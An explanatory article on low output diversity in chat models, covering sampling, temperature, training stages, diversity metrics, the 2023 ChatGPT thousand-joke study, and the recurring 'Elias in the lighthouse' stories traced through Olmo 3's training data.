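# Why chat models repeat the same jokes and stories: low output diversity, memorisation and training

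## How a chat model is trained and how it picks an answer

A chat model is a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are well-known products built on chat models. When a request has many good answers, chat models give surprisingly few of them. Users who ask for a joke in many separate conversations get the same handful of jokes, most of them old. Users who ask for a story get recurring names and settings, although no single source text contains the story. An answer that recurs in this way, word for word or as a recognisable variant, is a stock output. The underlying condition, in which a model concentrates its probability on a few of the many acceptable answers, is called mode collapse.

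Repeated jokes and stories could come from memorised text, habits learned in training, or both. Telling these causes apart requires knowing a little about how a model produces an answer and what its training rewards.

### Tokens, draws and temperature

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes this procedure. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

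The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so drawing one token at a time is an exact draw from the model's distribution over complete answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, makes this point formally. Every possible joke therefore has a definite probability, even though the model has no list of jokes to choose from. If each token of a thirty-token joke has a probability of 90 per cent, the complete joke comes out about 4 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per token, it comes out 74 per cent of the time. A joke that returns word for word in a large share of conversations must therefore be close to certain at nearly every step, once the opening words have settled which joke it is.

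Within one conversation, earlier answers are part of the model's input, so a second request for a joke draws from a different distribution than the first. A new conversation starts from the prompt alone, unless the product adds notes from earlier chats. Without such notes, a thousand new conversations with the same request are a thousand independent draws from the same distribution. If one joke appears in 300 of them, its probability is about 30 per cent.

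Before each draw, the software can sharpen or flatten the probabilities through a setting called temperature. Under the rule given in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025), the software raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. Suppose the request is "Name a fruit", each answer is a single token, and the model gives apple 50 per cent, banana 30 and mango 20. At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the three numbers become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total, 0.38, gives roughly 66, 24 and 11 per cent.

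| Temperature | Apple | Banana | Mango |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks "apple" every time. A low temperature can therefore cause repetition by itself, so an experiment on stock outputs is hard to interpret unless its report gives the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the draws follow the model's own probabilities, so any repetition comes from the model rather than the temperature setting.

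Raising the temperature is often a disappointing cure for repetition, for reasons Verine and colleagues explain. At most points in a sentence only a few tokens are acceptable, but softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, and a higher temperature makes all the unacceptable ones more likely. In an invented example, the three fruits share 99.9 per cent of the probability and 100,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.1 per cent. At a temperature of 1.5 the nonsense tokens take about a quarter of the draws, and at 2 they take about 85 per cent. In a simplified model that Verine and colleagues analyse, the share of good text within the model's reach typically rises with temperature at first, peaks, and then falls below its level at a temperature of 1. Developers often add a cut-off such as nucleus sampling, or top-p, which draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose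 probabilities reach a chosen total. This removes the nonsense tokens but cannot make a rare joke common.

### What each training stage rewards

Training begins with pretraining on a very large collection of web pages, books, code and papers. Pretraining rewards the model only for giving a high probability to the token that comes next. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published every stage and dataset. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by shorter stages on selected material and on long documents.

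The product is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. However, a present-day base model may already have been trained on a good deal of chat-like text. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training.

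Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with example answers. The reward is the same as in pretraining, except that developers normally count only the tokens of the answer, so that the model learns to produce replies and not questions. Lambert's figures show a shift in where the examples come from. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, used about 10,000 examples, written mainly by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly generated by other models such as GPT-4o. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it can pass one chat model's habits directly to the next.

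The next stage, preference tuning, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. The gap between two scores predicts how likely the higher-scoring answer is to be chosen, with a one-point gap meaning a 73 per cent chance and a two-point gap 88 per cent. The chat model then generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

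Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't need the separate network. It trains directly on the pairs, widening the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one. Both probabilities are measured against those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which the tuning started. Neither method rewards variety, so a hundred copies of one good joke earn the same reward as a hundred different jokes that are equally good.

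The term "human feedback" can also be misleading, because preference data can be made without a person comparing two answers. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data for Olmo 3 consist of 125,000 pairs labelled by a heuristic, 125,000 pairs in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse answers from those of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs that are also synthetic.

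The remaining stage is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards (usually called "verifiable" rewards). The model trains on problems whose answers a program can test. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must sum all primes below 20, and its response gets a reward of 1 if it ends in 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's function on known inputs and checks the results. The steps leading to an answer don't directly affect the reward. A joke has no answer to check, so this kind of reward can affect joke-telling only indirectly, through other changes that training makes to the model. Some recipes add other rewards at this stage. For example, the final round of training for DeepSeek R1, an influential Chinese reasoning model, combined checkable problems with preference reward models.

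Training in practice is more complicated than a sequence of four stages. Leading developers repeat rounds of tuning, and for several 2026 models, developers trained specialist models in separate fields and then distilled them into a single model. Lambert counts nine such specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. In many open projects, post-training is still the smaller part of the work. Ettinger and colleagues needed roughly 56 days to train their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with about 47 spent on the base model and 9 on everything after it.

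### Measuring how far a model has moved

Both RLHF and DPO hold the new model close to the reference model, and both measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words: for each possible answer, take the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference model, then average these logarithms, counting each answer as often as the new model gives it. With P for the new model and Q for the reference model,

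$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{x}P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In RLHF, developers multiply it by a coefficient, beta, and subtract this KL penalty from the reward. A large beta keeps the model close to its starting point.

In the fruit example, the penalty for always giving an answer that was already popular is less than half the penalty for always giving an unpopular one. With the original probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent as the reference, and using natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for answering "apple" every time and 1.61 for answering "mango" every time. Moving to the probabilities in the table's row for a temperature of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.06.

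KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping P and Q changes the result. If the new model never says "banana" and the reference model sometimes does, the swapped divergence is infinite. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the swapped direction, with the training text first, as Verine and colleagues and Lambert both derive. They therefore penalise a model heavily for giving almost no probability to something that people write. RLHF puts the new model first, so the heavy penalty falls on answers to which the reference model gives little probability, while dropping a possible answer altogether adds comparatively little penalty. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models removed the KL penalty as their reinforcement learning runs grew longer, since checkable rewards are harder to exploit than a reward model's scores.

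### Repeating, copying and writing badly

Complaints about stale chat-model prose often treat low diversity, reproduction and low quality as one problem. Low diversity means that sampling a model many times yields few different answers, so it can't be detected from a single joke. Reproduction means that an answer matches an existing text, word for word or nearly so, and one joke is enough to establish it if the source is found. Low quality means that the answer is poor, wherever it came from and however rarely it appears.

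Answers can be good individually but monotonous as a set. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared the answers of people and of many language models to creative prompts. The models' answers looked creative individually, but they resembled one another much more than the people's answers did, even after accounting for related models and for differences in how people and models structure a response. Setting a very high temperature has the opposite effect, producing answers that vary widely but don't make sense.

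Models can repeat an idea without copying text. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked to "Write a metaphor involving time" default to rivers. The wording changes between answers, so a search for matching sentences could find nothing even if every answer compares time to a river. The comparison is ancient, but finding an unoriginal idea is different from finding a reproduced text.

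A model could in theory copy every answer from its training data and still rarely repeat itself. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case called "perfect memorization", in which a model's output amounts to a random pick from its training examples. With millions of different examples to pick from, hardly any answer would appear twice.

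Actual chat models copy in smaller pieces. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran 3,696 ordinary prompts through models of that year and searched for the output in ten terabytes of web text. On average, 8 to 15 per cent of the generated text lay in strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. In extreme cases, nearly the whole answer matched text online, often pieced together from several sources. Fifty characters is short, and some matches were stock phrases that anyone might write. When a model tells a familiar joke again, it both repeats its own earlier output and reproduces existing text, which is probably why the two are easy to confuse.

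Repetition is also not a fault in itself. A model should answer "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra" in every conversation. For this reason, Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variation is good or bad depends on the task. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight kinds. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers, so a model that always replies "Spain" is accurate but lacks variety. A mathematics problem allows different methods but only one result. A request for a riddle or a story has no correct answer, so a user can reasonably expect plot, setting or tone to change.

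People agree less often about whether two stories are meaningfully different than about whether two factual answers are. Jain and colleagues asked raters to compare pairs of answers, and their judgements matched 99 per cent of the time on questions with one correct answer and 74 per cent of the time on creative writing. Any count of "different" jokes or stories therefore depends partly on what the person counting treats as different.

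## A thousand requests for a joke, and how repetition is counted

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jentzsch and Kersting asked it for a joke a thousand times for their paper *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023). While trying out the chatbot, they had noticed that it kept repeating the same jokes, and that these jokes were surprisingly well made. They suspected that ChatGPT was reproducing jokes from its training data, or even picking them from a list that OpenAI had built into it.

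ChatGPT ran on the GPT-3.5 model at the time. It had no official programming interface, so the researchers used a small program to send prompts to the public website, at no more than 74 an hour. They used ten wordings, such as "I would love to hear a joke", and opened a new conversation for every request. They collected the jokes from 22 to 31 January. Two further experiments, in which ChatGPT explained and classified jokes, ran until 1 March. The thousand requests produced 1,008 jokes, because one wording ("do you know any good jokes?") sometimes produced several in one reply. The wording apparently made no other difference, although the paper's sentence on this point is missing a "not".

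The researchers then grouped the jokes in three steps. Removing exact duplicates left 348 different texts. Many of these differed only in their line breaks or in an opening such as "How about this one", and stripping those out left 128. Finally, the researchers merged different wordings of the same pun. For example, they counted the question of why the bicycle fell over and the question of why it didn't stand up by itself as one joke, because the answer to both is that it was "two-tired". This gave 25 recurring jokes, which make up about nine-tenths of the jokes ChatGPT told.

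It is easy to misread the last number. ChatGPT told more than 25 different jokes, and the 25 are only the frequent ones, the rarest of which came up five times. The paper doesn't give the total number of different jokes. These are the five most frequent:

| Joke | Times told | Share of 1,008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did the scarecrow win an award? Because he was outstanding in his field. | 140 | 13.9% |
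| Why did the tomato turn red? Because it saw the salad dressing. | 122 | 12.1% |
| Why was the math book sad? Because it had too many problems. | 121 | 12.0% |
| Why don't scientists trust atoms? Because they make up everything. | 119 | 11.8% |
| Why did the cookie go to the doctor? Because it was feeling crumbly. | 79 | 7.8% |

### What the joke counts could and could not show

Jentzsch and Kersting took the uneven counts as evidence against a built-in list. A program that picks at random from 25 jokes would tell each one about 37 times in 920 draws, and nearly always between 25 and 49 times. The actual counts range from 5 to 140. However, the uneven counts only rule out a list whose jokes are all equally likely, since a weighted list could produce any counts. The jokes outside the 25 are better evidence, because many are garbled versions that nobody would have put on a list.

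The paper counts 99 jokes outside the 25 frequent ones and describes about half of them as modifications of those 25. In one, a duck instead of a chicken crosses the playground "to get to the other slide". In another, a man puts his money in the blender because he wants "to make time fly", a punch line that belongs to a joke about a watch. A third changes the sad math book to a sad physics book, which still works but slightly less well. Some of the other jokes may have been new.

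The researchers report that all 25 are existing jokes and that an ordinary web search finds them in exactly the same wording. This may not be true of at least one of them. Commenters on a June 2023 Language Log post, *ChatGPT has a sense of humor (sort of)*, couldn't make sense of the seventh most frequent joke, in which a frog calls his insurance company because "he had a jump in his car". One of them guessed that it was a mistaken combination. ChatGPT told it 36 times, so a joke can be repeated often without being a good copy of anything. A search result also shows only that a joke is online now, not that the model learned it from there.

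The paper gives slightly inconsistent totals for the 25 jokes. They cover 917 of the 1,008 in one place and 909 in another, and the counts in the appendix add up to 920. The paper also states that the top four make up more than half of the jokes, but their counts add up to 502, which is 49.8 per cent of 1,008. The researchers may have used the total of 920 instead, which would make it 55 per cent. The main result still holds, because all three totals are above 90 per cent of 1,008.

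The bigger limitation is that the experiment couldn't show why ChatGPT repeated itself. The researchers had no access to the base model, so they couldn't check whether the repetition was there before post-training. They also couldn't set the temperature or search the training data. They presume that ChatGPT memorised the most frequent jokes in training, perhaps during RLHF, and say they would test this if they got access to the training details. They also didn't collect jokes from people for comparison, although they point out that people, too, mostly retell jokes they have heard.

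### The chance of hearing the same joke twice

"The same 25 jokes" is a memorable result but a poor measure of repetition. It gives a joke that ChatGPT told 140 times the same weight as one it told five times, and it depends on where the researchers cut off the list. The counts in the appendix allow a better calculation.

Suppose two people each ask for a joke. The scarecrow joke has a 140 in 1,008 chance of coming up, so the chance that both people hear it is that fraction multiplied by itself, or 1.9 per cent. Doing the same for the other 24 jokes and adding up the results gives the chance that the two people hear the same joke, whichever it is:

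$$\sum_i p_i^2=\frac{140^2+122^2+\dots+5^2}{1008^2}=\frac{78{,}068}{1{,}016{,}064}\approx 0.077$$

Here p is each joke's share of the responses. Two requests get the same joke 7.7 per cent of the time, or about one time in 13. A model choosing among 13 equally likely jokes would repeat itself about as often, so the effective number of outputs is about 13. The effective number is one divided by the chance of a match.

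This number changes little when the uncertainties in the data are taken into account. The calculation ignores the 88 jokes that the appendix leaves out, but even if all 88 were the same joke, the effective number would fall only to 11.8. How the jokes are grouped matters even less. The list has separate entries for a computer that goes to the doctor because it "had a virus" and one that goes because it "had a byte", and for a chicken that crosses the road and one that crosses the playground. Merging the jokes within each pair would give 12.9.

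Even with a one-in-13 chance that any two requests produce the same joke, repeats appear quickly because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of requests. Ten requests contain 45 pairs, so about 3.5 pairs will match on average. By the same counts, ten requests would produce about seven different jokes. A user who asks for a joke once a day would probably hear a repeat within the first week.

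### Counting different ideas

The most natural measure of repetition is the number of different answers, which depends on how many answers the researcher collects and what makes two of them different. Counting exact texts, as Jentzsch and Kersting did first, requires no judgement, but it treats an old joke with a new greeting as a different answer. By that count ChatGPT gave 348 different answers, but only 128 remained once the researchers had removed the openings and formatting.

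*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts ideas instead. It has 1,100 prompts that people would answer in many different ways. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. The model answers each prompt ten times, in separate conversations and at a temperature of 1. The score is the average number of different ideas among the ten answers to each prompt.

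Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot but new character names doesn't count as different. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to make the same judgement. The program then goes through the ten answers in order, comparing each with one randomly chosen member of every existing group. It puts the answer in the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does.

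Zhang and colleagues tested 20 chat models from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different ideas in ten answers and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, had the highest score, 6.74. Within a model family, larger models often gave less varied answers. Google's Gemma 2, for example, scored 5.66 in its smallest version, 3.25 in the middle one and 3.03 in the largest.

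Eight of the researchers answered the 100 handwritten prompts themselves, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. One prompt was to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains. Of the five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper, three were Silver Mist or Silvermist, and the other two began with Luna. The eight researchers gave eight different names, including Oolong and Greg. They all worked or studied at the same institution, so a broader group's answers would probably vary even more.

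The January 2023 ChatGPT's seven different jokes in ten requests would be above the average of every model in NoveltyBench, so the most famous case of a chatbot repeating its jokes was probably not an extreme one. The comparison is loose, because NoveltyBench averages over many kinds of prompt and groups answers by a different rule from the one Jentzsch and Kersting used.

A high count can also come from bad answers, so NoveltyBench has a second score that combines variety with quality. It assumes that after each answer, a user has an 80 per cent chance of asking for another. A reward model grades each answer from 1 to 10, but any answer that repeats an earlier idea gets zero. Later answers count for less because fewer users would get that far. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.81 and the smallest Gemma 2 scored 4.63, although Llama had produced more different ideas.

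The automatic grouping is the weak point. It agreed with the human labels on 79 per cent of the test pairs according to the main text, and on 71 per cent according to the appendix. It could hardly do much better on creative prompts, where human raters often disagree too. Errors of this size matter most for the lowest scores. If the program wrongly separated one in five pairs of equivalent answers at random, ten answers that all express one idea would count as two ideas on average. Real errors are less random, because nearly identical answers are easy to match, but the difference between scores of 1.8 and 2.3 still doesn't mean much.

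### Comparing words and comparing meanings

Other measures don't use grouping. The simplest counts how many of the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of answers are different. It takes little compute and needs no trained model, but it measures wording rather than content, and the 2023 jokes show that this can give badly misleading results.

The two versions of the bicycle joke contain 22 pairs of neighbouring words between them, of which 17, or 77 per cent, are distinct. Two different jokes, in which a cookie goes to the doctor because "it was feeling crumbly" and a banana goes because "it wasn't peeling well", contain 24 pairs, of which 17, or 71 per cent, are distinct. By this measure, the two different jokes are more alike than the two tellings of the same joke. Zhang and colleagues also tried several established measures of text overlap and found that they didn't match human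 judgements of which answers were equivalent.

Embedding similarity is meant to solve this problem. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researcher calculates the distance between every pair of answers and takes the average. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses a version in which 0 means that all the answers have the same meaning and 1 means that they are unrelated.

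Training can make a model's stories more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues had versions of Olmo 3 write 16 stories for each of a set of prompts. They measured variety of wording with a length-corrected score for distinct n-grams, which rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the version trained to reason before it answers. The average embedding distance, which measures variety of meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20 between the same two versions. Part of the rise in the n-gram score may reflect less repetition within each story, since a base model that gets stuck repeating a phrase would score low even if all its stories were different.

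Embeddings can also miss differences between texts. They depend heavily on topic and format, so two question-and-answer jokes about food can look alike even if their puns have nothing in common. They can also miss differences in what happens in a story. Karouzos and colleagues also tested stories with a model that judges whether one text contradicts another. By that measure, the trained models' stories still differed in their events, even though their embeddings had become similar.

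The average distance between answers also doesn't show how many different jokes they contain. If eight of 16 answers tell one joke and the other eight tell another, with a distance of 0.6 between the two jokes, the average over all pairs is 0.32. The average is the same for 16 different jokes that are each at a distance of 0.32 from all the others.

The Vendi score can tell these cases apart. It starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of answers, divides every entry by the number of answers, and calculates the table's eigenvalues. These are numbers that add up to one and show how the answers fall into groups. If the similarity is 1 for the same joke and 0 for different jokes, the eigenvalues are simply each joke's share of the answers. With λ for the eigenvalues, the score is

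$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

The score runs from 1, if all answers are identical, up to the number of answers, if they have nothing in common. In the example, the set of two jokes told eight times each scores 1.8, and the set of 16 different jokes scores 4.2. The second score is well below 16 because the jokes are still fairly similar. In the Olmo 3 experiment, the score for stories fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6.

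The Vendi score is also an effective number, but its formula gives more weight to rare answers than the one based on the chance of a match. Counting any two of the 2023 jokes as either identical or entirely different gives a Vendi score of about 23 if each of the 88 jokes missing from the appendix was unique. Leaving out those 88 jokes gives about 15. The effective number based on the chance of a match was 13. All three figures describe the same experiment, so an effective number is hard to interpret without its formula.

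### Estimating the jokes that never came up

None of these measures covers answers that the model could give but didn't give during the test. To estimate how common those are, divide the number of items seen exactly once by the size of the sample, which gives roughly the chance that the next item will be new. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953, reporting on wartime work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The formula also appears in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026).

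This works because each joke in the collection can be taken out in turn and treated as the next one to arrive. It would be new only if no copy remained in the collection, meaning that it had appeared exactly once. The share of "next" jokes that would have been new is therefore the share of jokes that appeared once.

Jentzsch and Kersting don't report how many of their jokes appeared only once. None of the 25 frequent jokes did, which leaves at most the other 99. The paper mentions three jokes that came up twice each, and these account for six of the 99, so no more than 93 appeared only once. After a thousand requests, the next joke would therefore have been new at most 9 per cent of the time. Even a new joke might well have been an old one with a duck in place of a chicken.

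The estimate shows how often new jokes would turn up, but not how many there are. A nine per cent chance of a new joke could be spread over 50 unseen jokes or a million. The estimate also depends on how jokes are grouped, since almost every joke is new if a changed greeting makes it count as different. It is also unreliable for small samples. If ten requests all return the same joke, the formula puts the chance of a new one at zero, which is certainly too low.

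### Repeated jokes on newer models

The main finding of 2023 still holds, in a stronger form, for at least one model of 2026, though the tests below used far fewer than a thousand requests. The clearest result is a by-product of *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026), which tested whether a secret word in a model's instructions would influence what the model wrote. Holtzman and West gave Claude Opus 4.6 a word such as "violin" or "justice", told it not to reveal the word, and asked for a short joke at a temperature of 1. Across 15 different words, Opus told the joke about scientists and atoms 11 times. The other four times, it told one about a man who asks a librarian for books on paranoia and learns that they are right behind him.

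Holtzman and West also ran the request 15 times without a secret, with the instruction "You are a creative writer." Opus told the library joke all 15 times. If the joke's probability were below 82 per cent, this would happen less than one time in 20, so the probability for this prompt was almost certainly higher. At a probability above 82 per cent, the effective number of jokes is below 1.5, compared with 13 for the ChatGPT of 2023.

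That doesn't necessarily mean Opus 4.6 would seem ten times as repetitive to its users. Adding an unrelated secret word changed its usual joke from the library one to the atoms one, so people whose requests or earlier conversations differ might hear different jokes. The 2023 experiment used ten wordings, while this one always used the same request. A fair comparison would need many wordings and hundreds of requests for each.

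Indirect evidence suggests that other models in the study behaved similarly. A second copy of each model saw two jokes and had to pick the one written with a particular secret word. For Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the second copy was right exactly 50.0 per cent of the time. Identical jokes would produce exactly this result, because the researchers showed each pair in both orders and the second copy could only choose by position. Varied jokes unrelated to the secret word would also give a result near 50 per cent, but it would be a strange coincidence for three models to score exactly 50.0. Holtzman and West also report that several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret word was.

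The atoms joke has persisted in newer models. It was fourth on the 2023 list, and in a 2025 forum post, *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, it was the first joke that OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each told. It also appears in *Persona Generators* (2026), which maps jokes by meaning. Most of the standard prompting methods in that study produced clusters of jokes about atoms, skeletons or a snail that walks into a car dealership. Skeletons were 24th on the 2023 list, but the snail joke was not on it.

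A slightly different request can produce other jokes. For Axios' *AI asks* (2025), journalists asked five chatbots in November 2025 for "the funniest joke you know". They got four different jokes, none on the 2023 list. Claude and Meta AI both told one about a man who asks a librarian for books on Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat. Axios printed one answer from each chatbot, so this can't show how often any of them would repeat its joke. The absence of the scarecrow and tomato jokes doesn't prove variety, since a model can replace its old stock jokes with new ones.

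Models are less consistent when they choose a joke than Opus was when it told one. *Cards Against LLMs* (2026) had models play a party game in which the player picks a card as the funniest response, then repeated the same rounds. Grok picked the same card both times in 63.3 per cent of the rounds, Gemini in 59.9, Claude in 59.8 and GPT in 49.5. Like the 7.7 per cent for the 2023 jokes, these figures are chances of a match, but they aren't comparable with it because the player chooses only from the cards on offer, not from every joke it could tell.

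In the most recent test, for TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (30 October 2026), the presenter Mikah Sargent asked GPT-6 for a short message to cancel dinner with a friend, rather than a joke. He asked five times, using a temporary chat each time with personalisation switched off. Three replies contained the words "I need to cancel dinner tonight". The other two used "I won't be able to make dinner tonight" and were identical word for word. Five requests are very few, and the ways to cancel dinner are limited, but none of the messages gave the friend a reason.

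## Repeated stories that no one wrote, shared by models from different companies

Nearly all of ChatGPT's stock jokes in 2023 were old jokes that a web search could find. Chat models also have a stock story about a lighthouse keeper named Elias, which has no known original. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) measured how often the story's elements appear, then looked for their source in Olmo 3's training data.

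They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo. They gave each model five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. This produced 20,000 stories totalling 12.8 million words. The researchers chose small models so they could generate more stories for the same money, and report that larger models in the same families write similar ones. The paper doesn't give a temperature, so they presumably used the services' default settings.

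Another model, GPT-5.4 Nano, then picked out the characters' first names, the settings and the professions. Hamilton and Mimno kept the 663 words that at least two of the four models used. They cut these to 11 "core" words, using a statistical test to find the point where a longer list stops covering many more stories: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the professions keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor.

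At least one core word appears in 88.3 per cent of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2 per cent, "keeper" in 48.1 and "Elias" in 26.5. Claude titled 56 per cent of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", so if two people each asked it for a story, both would get that title about 31 per cent of the time.

The paper's abstract describes little difference between the models. That is fair for the lighthouse but not for the names, as the rates for each model show:

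| Mentions per million words | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | Olmo 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

Heroes named Elias appear mainly in Gemini's stories. GPT uses the name Mara more often, Olmo more often uses Elara, and Claude hardly uses any of the three. All four models put their characters in lighthouses.

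### Following the words back through the training data

Lighthouses and the names Elias and Elara are rare in human-written fiction, so their frequency there doesn't seem to explain why models repeat them. Hamilton and Mimno checked a collection of 2,700 English-language novels published between 2007 and 2021. "Lighthouse" occurs 5.5 times per million words and "Elias" 2.7 times, while the rate for "Elara" rounds to zero. Among 272,600 human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from ideas that others post, 235 mention a lighthouse and three mention an Elara.

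The researchers next searched Olmo 3's pretraining collection of about 3.9 billion documents. They trained a small classifier to pick out the fiction, so that manuals and news reports wouldn't dilute the counts. Even in the fiction, the rates were 4.6 for "lighthouse", 4.0 for "Elias" and 1.2 for "Elara".

The same classifier found 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data. The three words are more common there than in any of the other human or training text, but still far rarer than in the stories Olmo writes. Dividing Olmo's own rate by the rate in its post-training stories shows how far the model amplifies each word:

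| Mentions per million words | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training stories | Olmo's own stories | Amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 194 times |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 | 71 times |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 61 times |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 17 times |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | 3.9 times |
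| conductor | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 0.12 times |

The calculation has to use Olmo's own stories because the paper's main comparison pools all four models, and three of them come from companies that don't publish their training data. GPT's stories are also so long that they make up about half of all the words. The pooled rates would give an amplification of 46 for "Elias", 11 for "Elara" and 298 for "lighthouse".

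The names and the lighthouse seem to have become common at different stages. "Elara" is 90 times as common in the post-training stories as in the pretraining fiction, and "Elias" 13 times, so much of their rise had already happened in the data. "Lighthouse" is only twice as common in the post-training stories, and nearly all of its rise happens in the model. Olmo also doesn't amplify every word in its training stories. It uses "conductor" about an eighth as often as they do.

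These ratios are approximate. In a test, about a quarter of the passages the classifier labelled as fiction were something else, which may lower the measured rates a little. A rate per million words also counts every mention, so a hero's name scores higher than a place mentioned once. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a factor of 194.

### Could 3,053 stories be enough?

Hamilton and Mimno report that 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, just under 4 per cent, contain a core word. (Their counts for the separate stages add up to 3,010, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The share rises from 3.0 per cent in the data for supervised fine-tuning to 8.0 per cent in the DPO data and 10.9 per cent in the data for reinforcement learning. But most of the stories with a core word, 2,092, are in the fine-tuning data.

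The requests also differ between the stages, so preference tuning may not be what teaches models the lighthouse story. Three-quarters of all the post-training stories come from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, or from data derived from it. Only 2.6 per cent of those stories contain a core word, compared with 20.4 per cent in a smaller dataset of requests with several constraints. If the later stages contain fewer requests for fan fiction, the share of core words would rise even if nobody preferred them.

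Another problem with the DPO figure is that Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected stories have just as many lighthouses, training on the pairs would do little to make lighthouses more likely in the model's stories. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it generates itself, so it isn't trained to imitate stories stored in the reinforcement learning dataset as it is with fine-tuning examples.

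The 4 per cent figure may also have the wrong denominator. The researchers sorted the post-training stories by topic and found much fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, as well as adult content. A user who asks for a story about a particular cartoon character won't get Elias. The relevant figure for "Write a story" is the share of answers to bare requests that contain a core word, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose that 500 of the 78,958 stories answered bare requests and 400 of those had a core word. A model that imitated its training data perfectly would then use a core word in 80 per cent of its answers to bare requests, without any amplification. The lighthouse stories cluster among generic fiction, which is consistent with this possibility but doesn't confirm it.

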